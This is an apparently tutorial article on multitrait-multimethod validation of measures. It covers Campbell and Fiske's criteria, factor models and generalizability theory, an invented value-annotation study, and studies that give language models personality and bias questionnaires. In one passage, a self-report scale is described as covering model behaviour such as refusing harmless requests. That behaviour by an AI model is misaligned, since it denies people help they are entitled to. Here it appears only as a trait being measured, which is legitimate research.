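Campbell and Fiske illustrated their criteria with a made-up matrix in which every validity correlation exceeded the cross-method correlations between different traits. Most of the real matrices they then reported looked much worse. Kelley and Krey's data on schoolchildren, which combined classmates' ratings with a word-association test, are an extreme case.

| Correlation | Made-up traits A and B | Courtesy and honesty |
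|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | .57 | .13 and .12 |
| Different traits, same method | .51 | .74 (ratings), .27 (test) |
| Different traits, different methods | .22 | .14 and .06 |

In the made-up matrix, the drop from .51 to .22 indicates method variance, provided the tests are about equally reliable. The validity correlation of .57 is higher than .51, so the first method passes the same-method comparison. The other two methods fail it, which Campbell and Fiske thought was typical of real tests.

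The correlation between courtesy and honesty drops from .74 in the classmates' ratings to an average of .10 across methods, more than twice the drop in the made-up example. School drive was the only one of the four traits whose validity correlation (.16) exceeded all its cross-method correlations with other traits, the highest of which was .15.

The assumption of equal reliability fails here because the word-association test had reliabilities of only .28 to .42, much lower than those of the ratings. Noise in the test must have lowered the cross-method correlations, so the drop from .74 to .10 overstates the method variance. But correcting for unreliability raises the four validity correlations only to between .18 and .28. The corrected correlation between courtesy ratings and the courtesy test is .27, while honesty ratings correlate with that test at .30. The test's poor reliability explains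 some of the poor result, but not the failure to tell the traits apart.

The invented matrix falls between these two. The method strongly affects its ratings, as it did the classmates' ratings, but ratings of the same value also agree across formats, whereas Kelley and Krey's methods barely agreed.

### Testing the criteria on latent correlations

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations mostly by eye, with some rough tests. In 2026, Marsh and colleagues proposed a more formal version that keeps the original criteria. It uses several indicators, such as three questionnaire items, for each combination of trait and method. A factor model separates what the indicators for each combination have in common from the noise in each one. The correlations between these common parts, called latent correlations, make up the matrix. Statistical software can calculate the difference between any two latent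 correlations, or between two averages of them, with a standard error.

Their data on motivation and achievement came from 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries, with school subject serving as the method. Students' self-concept in mathematics correlated at .51 with self-concept in physics, but at .35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics. The difference of .16 had a standard error of .015, giving an interval of about .13 to .19.

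A profile similarity index measures how consistent the pattern of between-trait correlations is across methods, by correlating the set from one method with the set from another. Chemistry, physics, biology and earth science had almost identical patterns, with indices of .99. Mathematics was a little different, at .83 to .86.

The invented formats all have indices above .99, but with only three values, high indices can arise by chance. Each set contains just three correlations, and two unrelated sets would reach an index of .90 about 14% of the time. The index also doesn't reflect how large the correlations are, so Marsh and colleagues compare the averages separately.

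| Format | Average same-method correlation | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | .46 | .63 |
| Pairwise comparison | .22 | .39 |
| Free text | .14 | .34 |

In the observed averages, free text appears to separate the values much better than comparisons do. After correction, the two are similar, and only the ratings differ noticeably.

The invented team could use latent correlations if it divided each format's crowdworkers into three groups and treated each group's scores as an indicator. Marsh and colleagues recommend at least three indicators and more than 200 cases as a conservative minimum, so 200 texts would be at the limit. The team would also need more than five free-text descriptions per text, because five split among three groups leaves only one or two in each.

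An advantage of this approach over Spearman's correction is that it can allow errors to correlate. Marsh and colleagues did this for similarly worded items, which they had identified in advance. The invented team could do the same for care and fairness ratings from the same group of crowdworkers, so that the workers' shared habits would not inflate the correlation between the two values. The model would still not remove a reaction to the rating format that all readers share, because that reaction is part of what the indicators have in common.

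### Common misreadings

A statistically significant correlation can still be very small. With 200 texts, any correlation above about .14 is significantly different from zero, but at .14 one measure explains only 2% of the variance in the other. In Campbell and Fiske's study of psychology students, self-ratings and teammates' ratings of "unshakable poise" correlated at .14, and ten of the 42 cross-method correlations with other traits were higher. By their rough test, the trait still showed validity at the .001 level. The test only checks whether a correlation is higher than more than half of its competitors, which is a much weaker requirement than the criterion.

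Large samples make this mistake easier. In Marsh and colleagues' data, correlations for the same trait in different subjects were on average .04 higher than those for different traits in the same subject. With 18,047 students, the standard error was only about .005, so the difference was highly significant, though Marsh and colleagues call it modest.

That average also hides large differences between traits. The table breaks it down using their published correlations, with the margins calculated before rounding.

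| Trait | Same trait, different subjects | Different traits, same subject | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | .76 | .15 | +.61 |
| Extrinsic motivation | .50 | .32 | +.17 |
| Self-concept | .34 | .51 | −.16 |
| Aspirations | .27 | .45 | −.18 |
| Intrinsic motivation | .31 | .54 | −.23 |

Three of the five traits fail the same-method comparison, and the average is positive only because of achievement. Students took a test of achievement but described the other four traits in a questionnaire. This difference in format may partly explain why achievement correlates weakly with the other traits, in which case achievement is less distinct than it looks.

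An average could mislead the invented team in the same way. Suppose authority scores from comparisons and free text had correlated at .05 instead of .42. The average validity correlation between those formats would still be .30, well above the average of .11 between different values. A report that gave only the averages would hide that the two formats barely agreed about authority. The team should therefore check the criteria for each value separately.

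Treating similar methods as independent is probably the most tempting mistake, because it produces the highest correlations. In another study by Borgatta, from 1955, observers recorded how often 125 people offered orientation to a group, first in free discussion and then in role play. The two records correlated at .74. The same people also made up conversations for pictures of groups, and the amount of orientation in these correlated with the observers' records at only .35 and .33. A researcher who had used only the two kinds of observation would have rated the measure much more highly.

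The invented team could make the same mistake by using a second rating scale as its second method. If the new scale worked just like the old one, the two would correlate at about .72 for the same value. That would look much more convincing than the .42 between ratings and comparisons, but care on one scale would also correlate at about .54 with fairness on the other. The gap of .18 would be slightly smaller than the .21 gap found with ratings and comparisons, so the second scale would provide no better evidence that the labels distinguish care from fairness.

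Low correlations between different values across methods are a good sign, but not proof, that the methods are independent. Campbell and Fiske note that a correlation near zero can also arise when two traits are negatively related and the methods share variance, because the two effects cancel out. The .04 correlation between care and authority could be the result of such cancellation if texts that express care tend to reject authority. The .08 correlation between fairness and authority makes this less likely, since the same cancellation would have to occur twice.

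## Estimating how much of a label is value and how much is method

The matrix suggests that the invented ratings contain a lot of method variance, but it does not show how much. To estimate the amount, the team needs a statistical model of how values and methods combine to produce scores. Confirmatory factor analysis estimates the shares of variance due to value and method in each format. Generalizability theory averages over formats and shows how many formats and raters a study needs.

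### The loadings behind the invented matrix

In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify which unobserved quantities, called factors, affect each score. Software then estimates how strongly each factor must affect the scores to reproduce the observed correlations. In the standard model for these designs, as *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* presents it, every score depends on trait factors, method factors and error. In the invented study, a text's score on value $v$ by method $m$ is

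$$x_{vm} = \lambda_m V_v + \mu_m M_m + e_{vm}$$

Here $V_v$ is how much of the value the text expresses, and $M_m$ is how much the method raises or lowers that text's scores on all values. The loadings $\lambda_m$ and $\mu_m$ give the strength of each effect. If the scores and factors all have a variance of 1, the value accounts for $\lambda_m^2$ of the score's variance and the method for $\mu_m^2$. Loadings can also differ between values, but here they are equal to keep the arithmetic simple. Two scores then correlate at

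$$r = \lambda_m\lambda_{m'}\rho_{vv'} + \mu_m\mu_{m'}\psi_{mm'}$$

where $\rho_{vv'}$ is the correlation between the two values and $\psi_{mm'}$ the correlation between the two method factors. Each equals 1 when the value or the method is the same.

The invented matrix follows from these loadings:

| Format | Value loading | Method loading | Value share | Method share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
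| Rating scale | .6 | .6 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| Pairwise comparison | .7 | .3 | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| Free text | .6 | .2 | 36% | 4% | 60% |

The method factors are uncorrelated. Care and fairness correlate at .5, fairness and authority at .2, and care and authority at .1. The correlation between care ratings and fairness ratings is therefore .6 × .6 × .5 from the values plus .6 × .6 from the shared method, or .54. Care ratings correlate with care comparisons at .6 × .7, or .42, and with fairness comparisons at .6 × .7 × .5, or .21. The other correlations are calculated the same way.

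Half the reliable variance in the ratings therefore comes from the annotation method. Ratings and free text both correlate with the value itself at .6, but free text is limited mainly by random error, while ratings are limited by both error and method. With enough raters to eliminate the error, free text would correlate with the value at .95 and ratings at only .71.

A real team has to work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. For care, the three validity correlations are the products $\lambda_R\lambda_P = .42$, $\lambda_R\lambda_T = .36$ and $\lambda_P\lambda_T = .42$, so

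$$\lambda_R^2 = \frac{.42 \times .36}{.42} = .36$$

The ratings have a reliability of .72, which leaves .36 for the method. With 200 texts, the value share calculated from these three correlations has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Software uses the whole matrix, which narrows the margin.

### When formats share method variance

Suppose the method factors for ratings and comparisons correlate at .5, perhaps because dramatic texts impress crowdworkers in both formats. Every correlation between the two formats then rises by .6 × .3 × .5, or .09. The validity correlations rise from .42 to .51, and the correlations between care and authority rise from .04 to .13.

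If the team still assumed uncorrelated methods, the same calculation would give a value share of 44% instead of 36% for ratings, and about 60% instead of 49% for comparisons. The figure for comparisons exceeds their reliability of .58, so their method variance would have to be negative, which is impossible. The team could at least tell from this improper solution that something is wrong, but they would have no such warning that the figure for ratings is inflated. The higher correlation between care and authority is another clue, but the team could easily miss it, because with 200 texts a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about .14.

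The obvious remedy, letting the method factors correlate, allows more than one explanation of the original invented matrix. Each column below reproduces all 36 correlations and all the reliabilities, apart from rounding in the table.

| | Uncorrelated methods | Correlated methods |
|---|---|---|
| Care with fairness | .50 | .38 |
| Fairness with authority | .20 | .00 |
| Care with authority | .10 | −.13 |
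| Value share: ratings, comparisons, text | 36%, 49%, 36% | 29%, 39%, 29% |
| Method share: ratings, comparisons, text | 36%, 9%, 4% | 43%, 19%, 11% |
| Rating method with comparison method | .00 | .29 |
| Rating method with text method | .00 | .33 |
| Comparison method with text method | .00 | .58 |

Method makes up 50% of the reliable variance of ratings in one solution and 60% in the other. The two solutions fit equally well because each format has the same loadings for every value, so more texts would not show which is right. The team would need outside evidence that the formats are independent or that care and authority are related. Real loadings usually differ a little, so there may be a single best solution, but very different solutions can fit almost as well.

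### Correlated methods, correlated residuals or a reference method

Marsh and colleagues describe the model with correlated methods as a conceptual gold standard because it treats traits and methods alike. They note that it often fails to converge or produces an improper solution, even with data simulated to match the model. Brannick and Spector, in *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, applied it to 18 published correlation matrices and had estimation problems with all but one. Their simulations showed that a trivial mistake about one parameter could prevent convergence.

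Fan and Lance (2016) report in *A Reformulated Correlated Trait–Correlated Method Model for Multitrait–Multimethod Data* that a version of the model with rewritten equations converged more often and gave fewer impossible values. But new equations add no information about which explanation of a matrix is correct. In 1989 Marsh had found in three studies that alternative versions tended to hide the signs of the problem without fixing it. In all three, at least some models also had "method" factors that seemed to contain trait variance. A large method factor in the invented ratings could likewise include real differences between the texts, such as how strongly their writers condemn or approve.

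A simpler model leaves out the method factors. It estimates the value factors and lets the residuals, the parts of the scores that the values do not explain, correlate within each format. In the invented ratings, the residuals account for .64 of the variance, of which .36 is shared between values, so they correlate at .36/.64, or .56. This model is usually easier to estimate, but it assumes that different formats have no method variance in common. If they do, the model attributes some of it to the values. This error may go unnoticed, because the model does not estimate a separate method variance, which could have revealed a problem by turning out negative.

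Eid's *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* proposed the CT-C(M−1) model, which has one fewer method factor than there are methods. The researcher chooses one method as the reference. The care factor then represents the reliable part of the care scores from that method, including any method variance. Each other method gets a method factor for whatever the reference cannot predict. For the same trait, the trait factor and these method factors are uncorrelated by definition.

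The method shares in this model depend on the reference. If the invented team chose ratings as the reference, 58% of the reliable variance in comparisons would count as specific to comparisons, compared with 24% if it chose free text and 16% in the model with three uncorrelated method factors. The comparisons themselves are the same in each case, but ratings predict them less well than free text does, because half the ratings' own reliable variance is method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validities of SCBE-30 Questionnaire*, which used this model for ratings of children by mothers, fathers and teachers, also notes that the model's results have to be read relative to the chosen reference.

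Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, tested how often such models fail. They simulated samples of 250 and 1,000 cases with one trait, three methods and three indicators per method. They generated some data from a model for interchangeable methods and the rest from the reference-method model, and fitted four models to every sample.

| Fitted model | No convergence, interchangeable methods | No convergence, structurally different methods |
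|---|---|---|
| Correlated methods | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| Uncorrelated methods, free loadings | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| Uncorrelated methods, equal loadings | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Reference method | 0.1% | 0.8% |

When the models with correlated methods or free loadings converged, they generally passed the usual tests of fit, whichever process had produced the data. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model separates value from method correctly. The simulation is less fair as a comparison of the models, because Geiser and colleagues generated data only from the two models they consider suitable. With a single trait, there were also no correlations between different traits to help estimate the correlated-methods model. But Brannick and Spector's results with real matrices suggest that that model's problems are not just a product of this simulation.

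Geiser and colleagues also studied method factors that "collapse", meaning that none of their loadings differs significantly from zero. In an earlier study of quality of life by Chen and colleagues, most loadings on the factor specific to mental health were not significant, and the researchers dropped it. The general factor then represented mental health more than quality of life as a whole. In the invented study, the method loading for free text is only .2, so its factor could easily collapse. The team would then have in effect made free text the reference without choosing to, and the value factors would represent whatever free text measures.

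Marsh and colleagues report that experts disagree on which model to use. Geiser and colleagues base the choice on how the methods were selected. Crowdworkers drawn from one pool are interchangeable, so their loadings should be equal, which the team can test. Formats and rater types, such as experts and authors, are fixed choices, which favours using one method as a reference. Before seeing the results, the team should choose the method it has most reason to think valid or, failing that, the most distinctive one.

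That model estimates how much each format adds to the reference, but the invented team wants to know how much of every format is method. The team could first fit a model with uncorrelated methods, then refit it with the method correlations fixed at several plausible values and report how much the shares change. If method still accounted for about half the variance in ratings at each of those values, the conclusion would not depend on an assumption that the data cannot test.

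### Generalising over formats and raters

Generalizability theory treats the formats and raters in a study as samples from a larger set that the researcher would also have accepted. It estimates how well the scores represent the average over that larger set, which Cronbach and colleagues called the universe score in 1972. *Generalizability Theory as Construct-Related Evidence of the Validity of Job Performance Ratings* applied it to ratings of 256 Air Force jet engine mechanics by peers, supervisors and the mechanics themselves on three different forms, so one analysis could separate several sources of error.

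A simple estimate needs only averages from the matrix. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, illustrate it with a 1980 study by King, Hunter and Schmidt, in which five raters judged people on four aspects of job performance. Correlations averaged .29 when both rater and aspect differed, .52 for different aspects with the same rater, and .42 for the same aspect with different raters. The .29 estimates the variance of a person's general level. Subtracting it from the other two averages leaves a variance of .23 for halo and only .13 for differences between the aspects, which the raters were supposed to distinguish.

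The same subtractions work for the invented texts, calculated here from the loadings before rounding.

| Component | What it means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The text scores high on every value in every format | .107 |
| Text × value | It scores high on one value in every format | .293 |
| Text × format | It scores high on every value in one format | .164 |
| Text × value × format | It scores high on one value in one format only | .002 |
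| Raters and noise | Another panel would give a different score | .433 |

Differences in the average score between values or formats do not affect the correlations, so they do not appear. Schmitt and Stults point out that the three-way component cannot be told apart from error without repeated measurement. The team has repeated measurements because it scored each format twice, once from each half of its crowdworkers.

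The text × value component is always signal because it distinguishes care from fairness and authority across formats. The text × format and text × value × format components are method variance. The text component is harder to classify. It is signal if some texts really express more of all three values, but method variance if something else, such as dramatic writing, affects the labels in all three formats.

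Schmitt and Stults describe a 1978 study by Holzbach that removed an overall rating from supervisors' more specific ratings. The average correlation between the specific ratings fell from .62 to .12. Schmitt and Stults object that removing the overall rating treats everything general as error. Subtracting the invented texts' general level would also make the scores ipsative. The team therefore keeps that level as signal but warns that formats may share method variance.

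For one value averaged over $F$ formats, with $K$ panels of the usual size in each, the coefficient for generalising over formats and raters is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_t + \sigma^2_{tv}}{\sigma^2_t + \sigma^2_{tv} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{tf} + \sigma^2_{tvf}}{F} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{FK}}$$

where $t$, $v$ and $f$ stand for text, value and format, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the variance from raters and noise. It estimates how strongly the scores would correlate with scores from a new set of equally many formats and raters.

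| Invented design | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| One format, one panel | .40 |
| One format, three panels | .56 |
| Three formats, one panel each | .67 |
| One format, unlimited panels | .71 |
| Three formats, unlimited panels | .88 |

Three panels in three formats do better than three panels in one format, because averaging over formats reduces both method variance and error. A conventional project that uses only one format can never exceed .71 on average, however many raters it adds.

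Analysing the individual ratings would split the last component into a rater's leniency toward all texts, a rater's liking for a particular text, and noise. The text × format component also includes some halo, because one panel rates each text for all three values. Researchers can estimate such components with crossed random-effects models, which *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* fits with the R package PLmixed.

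Generalizability theory also makes the strong assumption that the formats are a random sample. Schmitt and Stults doubt that traits or methods are sampled randomly in most studies, and three formats that a team picked because they were unlike are not a random sample. The theory also averages over differences between formats. The .164 for text × format combines a large method effect in ratings with a tiny one in free text, so a coefficient of .40 for "one format" describes neither. The theory is most useful for deciding how to spend a budget on formats and raters, while the factor model is better for finding which format has the large method effect.

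### Yes/no labels and few formats

The usual factor models are designed for scores with many levels. They are poorly suited to yes/no labels, whose correlations, like kappa, depend on how common the label is. If two annotators' impressions correlate at .60, their labels correlate at .41 when each says "yes" to half the texts, but at .27 when each says "yes" to 5%. Labels with similar rates also tend to correlate more strongly than labels with different rates, so a format that makes people say "yes" unusually often can appear to have a method factor even if its only effect is to lower the threshold for saying "yes".

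A tetrachoric correlation reduces this problem. It uses the yes/no table to estimate the correlation between the impressions, assuming that they follow a normal distribution, and researchers can then use it in a factor model. But the estimate is still unreliable when a value is rare. At a rate of 5%, each annotator marks ten of the 200 texts, and they have about three of those in common. An estimate that depends on three texts is too unstable to separate value from method. The team can add texts that express the rare value, or average the labels of several raters to get a graded score.

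Hubert and Baker's 1978 method tests the pattern of the matrix without assuming normal scores. In the invented matrix, the validity correlations average .40, while all 36 correlations average .22. The test calculates how often randomly reassigning the value and format names among the nine measures would produce a validity diagonal that averages .40 or more. It can show that the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not correct for differences in reliability or estimate the method share of a particular format.

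The number of formats matters too. With only ratings and comparisons, the team would know that the two value loadings multiply to .42, which fits .6 and .7 but also .7 and .6. It can still separate them if it knows the reliabilities and assumes that each format affects all values equally. The correlation between care and fairness is then .21/.42, or .5, and

$$\lambda_R^2 = \frac{\text{reliability} - \text{same-method correlation}}{1 - \rho} = \frac{.72 - .54}{1 - .5} = .36$$

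This calculation is sensitive to errors in the estimated reliability. If the estimate were .77 instead of .72, the value share would rise from 36% to 46%. The same error would raise it to only about 42% if the team used care and authority, which correlate at only .1, so a pair of distant values gives a steadier estimate. The team needs at least two formats to separate value from method, and a third is safer still, because the team can then calculate the loadings from the validity correlations and use the reliabilities as a check.

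### Published estimates of method variance

*Measurement models for the Schwartz values* (1993) applied factor models to people's own values. In the study, 224 people aged 18 to 73 completed Schwartz's inventory twice, six weeks apart, and each of the ten values was analysed separately. Latent state-trait models divide a score into a stable trait, the effect of the occasion, a method effect and error. Such a model fitted best for nine of the ten values. For the tenth, a model with a trait and method factors but no effect of occasion was acceptable.

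Stable differences between people accounted for the largest share of the variance. Method also accounted for much of it, and occasion had a small but significant effect on nine values. This is direct evidence that method matters in measuring values, but "method" here means something narrower than format. Everyone answered the same inventory, so the method factors could only reflect differences between its parts. Any tendency that affected the whole inventory on both occasions would have counted as trait. The result therefore does not show how much a rating scale would differ from pairwise comparisons, or how much method contributes to labels for texts.

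Most published estimates of method variance come from other fields. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2023) collected seven studies that used factor models to divide the variance of earlier measurements.

| Study | Data | Trait | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cote and Buckley, 1987 | 70 matrices, business and social science | 42% | 26% | 32% |
| Williams and others, 1989 | 11 matrices, perceptions of jobs (medians) | 48% | 25% | 21% |
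| Buckley and others, 1990 | 61 matrices, various constructs | 42% | 22% | 36% |
| Doty and Glick, 1998 | 28 matrices, social science | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| Mishra, 2000 | 6 matrices, health care | 36% | 30% | 34% |
| Ketokivi and Schroeder, 2004 | 164 manufacturing plants | 36% | 18% | 46% |
| Lance and others, 2010 | 18 matrices | 40% | 18% | 42% |

The average estimates are 41% trait variance, 24% method variance and 33% error. The studies agree fairly well, but they used the kinds of factor model whose problems are described above. If such a model assigns some trait variance to the method factors, or the reverse, applying it to more matrices won't correct the mistake.

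Researchers disagree about how much harm this method variance does. *Method Variance in Organizational Research Truth or Urban Legend?* (2006) argues that the popular belief that a shared method automatically inflates correlations is an urban legend. In 2010 Lance and co-authors accepted that a shared method inflates correlations but found that random error lowered them by almost as much. Podsakoff and colleagues regard method variance as a serious problem, partly because it also makes measures look more reliable and valid than they are. They add that it can lower a correlation between two constructs as well as raise it.

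The offset is real, but it is exact only for certain correlations. If two constructs correlate at $\rho$ and one method measures both, the observed correlation is the trait share times $\rho$, plus the method share. With Lance and co-authors' averages of 40% and 18%, a true correlation of .30 is observed as .40 × .30 + .18 = .30. But a true correlation of 0 is observed as .18, and one of .60 as .42. Correlations may be about right on average while unrelated constructs look related and closely related ones look more distinct than they are.

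This matters more for value labels than for much organizational research, because the aim is often to tell values apart. In the invented ratings, care and fairness correlate at .54, close to their true correlation of .50, but care and authority correlate at .40, four times their true correlation of .10. A team that checked only closely related values, such as care and fairness, would conclude that the rating scale had not distorted the correlations.

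Spector, Rosen and colleagues (2019) argue in *A New Perspective on Method Variance* that each measure has its own mix of sources of method variance, so two measures that use the same method need not share the same distortion. Results from the manufacturing plants support this. Ketokivi and Schroeder compared reports from plant managers, superintendents and research coordinators, and method accounted for 25% of the variance in reports on product quality but only 4% for price. Reports on price may leave less room for opinion. The invented example, in which a format affects all values equally, is therefore probably too simple. Ratings might contain little method variance for a concrete value such as preventing harm and a lot for a vaguer one such as purity.

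Brannick, Chan and colleagues (2010) concluded in a panel discussion, *What Is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?*, that most techniques for detecting or removing method variance have some use but none prevents faulty inferences. A team therefore cannot simply subtract other fields' 24% average from its own labels. It also cannot use the variance ratios from Reiter and colleagues' tweet study to estimate how much of each label is method, because those ratios concern how many tweets get a label. It needs an estimate for each value in each format, based on texts like those it plans to label.

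## Judging whether a study has separated value from method

A study can report "convergent validity", or even print a multitrait-multimethod matrix, without having separated values from methods, because researchers use these terms for quite different analyses. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) counts it as convergent validity when questionnaire items have loadings above .50 on the factor they should measure. Items that share a rating scale could pass that test because of the scale. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets a higher standard for tests of models' abilities by requiring discriminant validity too, though tests that all use multiple-choice questions would still share a method. Five questions help a reader find out what a study actually did:

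1. Which scores did the researchers correlate, and across what: texts, people, models or prompts?
2. How different were the methods?
3. Do the results show that the measures can tell one value from another?
4. Did the researchers randomise or cross order and wording?
5. How precise are the estimates?

Four studies of language models show why the answers matter. The same questions apply to them, although they concern models' own traits and behaviour rather than labels for texts. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave models two questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. A later version covers 18 models up to the GPT-4o generation, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language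 Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in everyday tasks. Contreras compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a multitrait-multimethod framework for evaluating models.

| Study | Cases | Methods compared | Same trait, different methods |
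|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 1,250 prompts within each model | Two rating-scale questionnaires | Up to .90 on average |
| Jung and colleagues | 16 models | Rating-scale questionnaires and everyday tasks | Negative or weakly positive |
| Contreras | 25 models | Self-ratings and human ratings of behaviour | .09 on average |
| Sakhawat and colleagues | None | Proposed changes to prompts | No data |

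### What the correlations run across

The .90 and the .09 measure different things. Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 short biographies with five instructions and five ways of presenting the answer options, for a total of 1,250 prompts. Each model answered both questionnaires under every prompt, and the researchers correlated the scores across prompts. GPT-4o's average correlation of .90 means that prompts that produced high scores for a trait, such as extraversion, on one questionnaire also tended to do so on the other. It doesn't show that the two questionnaires would rank the 18 models alike.

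Jung and colleagues object that such results could depend on the chosen biographies. Like Contreras, they treat each model as one individual, which is how most people use these tests, but this makes the sample small.

The 1,250 prompts are also not all independent, because each biography appears in 25 of them. If only the biographies affected the answers, there would be 50 independent cases, and a correlation of .90 would have a 95% interval of about .83 to .94, compared with .89 to .91 for 1,250 independent cases. The correlation is high either way, but the wider interval makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

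### How different the methods were

The two personality questionnaires come from different research traditions and have 300 and 44 items, but both ask a model to rate statements about itself. Each prompt also used the same biography, instruction and answer options for both. A set of answer options that pushed a model toward high ratings could therefore shift its scores on both questionnaires in the same direction. This places the .90 correlation closer to reliability than to validity on Campbell and Fiske's continuum.

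Serapio-García and colleagues also gave the models 11 other questionnaires. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at .74 with achievement, .73 with conformity and .59 with security on a version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers accepted a correlation as evidence of validity if it was at least as high as the one found in people. That rule is too lenient when both questionnaires use rating scales, because shared method variance can raise the models' correlation above the human one.

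In another experiment, the researchers had models write social media posts, a method much less similar to a questionnaire. But the prompts told the models which personality to adopt, using adjectives such as "talkative" with qualifiers such as "extremely". A model that follows this instruction will show the trait in both its questionnaire answers and its posts. The result is therefore stronger evidence that prompts can shape a model's output than that questionnaire answers show how the model behaves without such prompts.

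Contreras's methods differed far more. His questionnaire covered behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests, so its poor results cannot be explained by a mismatch with human personality traits. The self-reports had reliabilities of .93 or higher, but their average correlation with human ratings of behaviour had a 95% interval of −.07 to .18. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain this low correlation. Their reliabilities of .31 to .62 would have allowed observed correlations of up to .55 to .78, depending on the trait. After correction for unreliability, the correlations for four of the five traits were still between −.18 and .26.

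Both the rater and the format changed between the self-reports and the behaviour ratings, so the gap alone does not show which was responsible. But models' self-reported verbosity also correlated at only .12 with the number of words they wrote, a measure that needs no rater.

Jung and colleagues used tasks even less like a questionnaire. The models wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men, recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. GPT-4o classified which action the advice supported and matched human coders on 88 of 100 answers. For sexism and racism, models that behaved in a more biased way tended to score as less biased on the questionnaires. Jung and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires do not reflect how models behave.

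That conclusion depends on the tasks being good measures, and the scoring of the letters has a flaw. The sexism score partly depends on whether letters for women contain more "communal" words, such as "warm" and "caring". The published list of these words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so "her training" counts as communal language and "his training" does not. This raises every model's sexism score by an amount that depends partly on how often the model uses pronouns, which could change the ranking of the models. The flaw cannot explain the negative result for racism, which came from a different task.

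### Whether the measures distinguish traits

Serapio-García and colleagues report the average correlation between scores for the same trait and its average distance from the correlations between different traits. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the third column below.

| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Different traits, two questionnaires | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B, no instruction training | .05 | .29 | −.24 |
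| Flan-PaLM 8B | .69 | .46 | .23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .56 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .42 | .48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .39 | .51 |

The researchers required a gap of at least .40, which GPT-3.5 Turbo does not reach despite its convergent correlation of .84. GPT-4o does, but its scores for different traits still have an absolute correlation of .42, whereas the Big Five correlate only weakly in people. This may be because a pleasant biography makes a model describe itself favourably on every trait. The gap also excludes correlations between different traits on the same questionnaire, so it tests Campbell and Fiske's second criterion but not their third.

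Jung and colleagues base what they call "convergent validity" on correlations between different traits measured by one method. Across 17 models, sexism correlated at .47 with racism, authority at .43 with benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need men's protection), and fairness at −.37 with hostile sexism. These correlations match findings in people, but with so few models, all three intervals include zero, and the largest correlation could be anywhere from about −.03 to .78. Campbell and Fiske would use "convergence" for the comparison of a questionnaire with a task on the same trait, which Jung and colleagues call ecological validity.

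Contreras also presents a matrix of his five scales against the Big Five and calls it a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The two questionnaires measure different traits, so the matrix has no validity diagonal, and both use the same five-point response scale. The matrix helps show that his scales do not simply repeat the Big Five, though with 25 models even that is uncertain. The highest correlation was .53, and none remained significant after correcting for 25 correlation tests.

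Sakhawat and colleagues use language closest to Campbell and Fiske's, but their matrix contains no data. Its traits are a model's stability, the position of its answers relative to a chosen reference, and how well it covers opposing views. Its methods are changes to the prompt, such as paraphrasing, translation and giving the model a persona. They also split an observed result into trait, method and error, much like the score model for value labels. Without data, they cannot show that any trait converges across methods or differs from the others.

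The proposed formulas would also distort the results. Paraphrase instability is the average distance between a model's answers to reworded questions and the centre of those answers. Linguistic divergence is the average distance between the centres for different languages, divided by paraphrase instability. Suppose two models' answers both move 1.5 units between languages, while paraphrasing moves the first model's answers by 1.5 units and the second's by 0.5. Their linguistic divergence scores are 1 and 3, so the model that is steadier under paraphrasing looks less stable under translation. The framework treats both scores as measures of instability, but the division lowers linguistic divergence as paraphrase instability rises. To test whether the two measures converge, a team would have to correlate paraphrase instability with the undivided distance between languages.

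### Order and wording

Jung and colleagues compared the original questionnaires with three variants: reworded items, reversed answer options and changed punctuation. When the options were reversed, Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, but Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19%. A one-point move on the scale counts the same as a complete reversal in these percentages, so they don't show how far the scores moved. The researchers also made only one change at a time, so their results don't show whether the effect of answer order depends on the wording.

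Contreras randomised positive and negative wording for the people who rated behaviour, but used one fixed prompt for the models' self-reports, without testing paraphrases. Serapio-García and colleagues varied the prompts systematically and presented every item separately, which removed any effect of item order. But both questionnaires shared each variation, so the shared wording could still have contributed to the agreement between them. They could have checked this by correlating scores from one questionnaire with scores from the other, using the same biography but different instructions and answer options.

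### What to do with each pattern of results

Suppose the care ratings, comparisons and free-text scores in the invented example barely correlate with one another. The team should first look for ordinary causes, such as unreliable scores, texts that hardly differ in care, or a definition of care that changed between formats. If none of these explains the result, the team has three separate measures and no evidence yet that any of them captures care. Averaging them would hide the problem. The average of three uncorrelated scores with equal variance correlates at .58 with each of them simply because it includes each one, and that correlation can be mistaken for evidence of validity.

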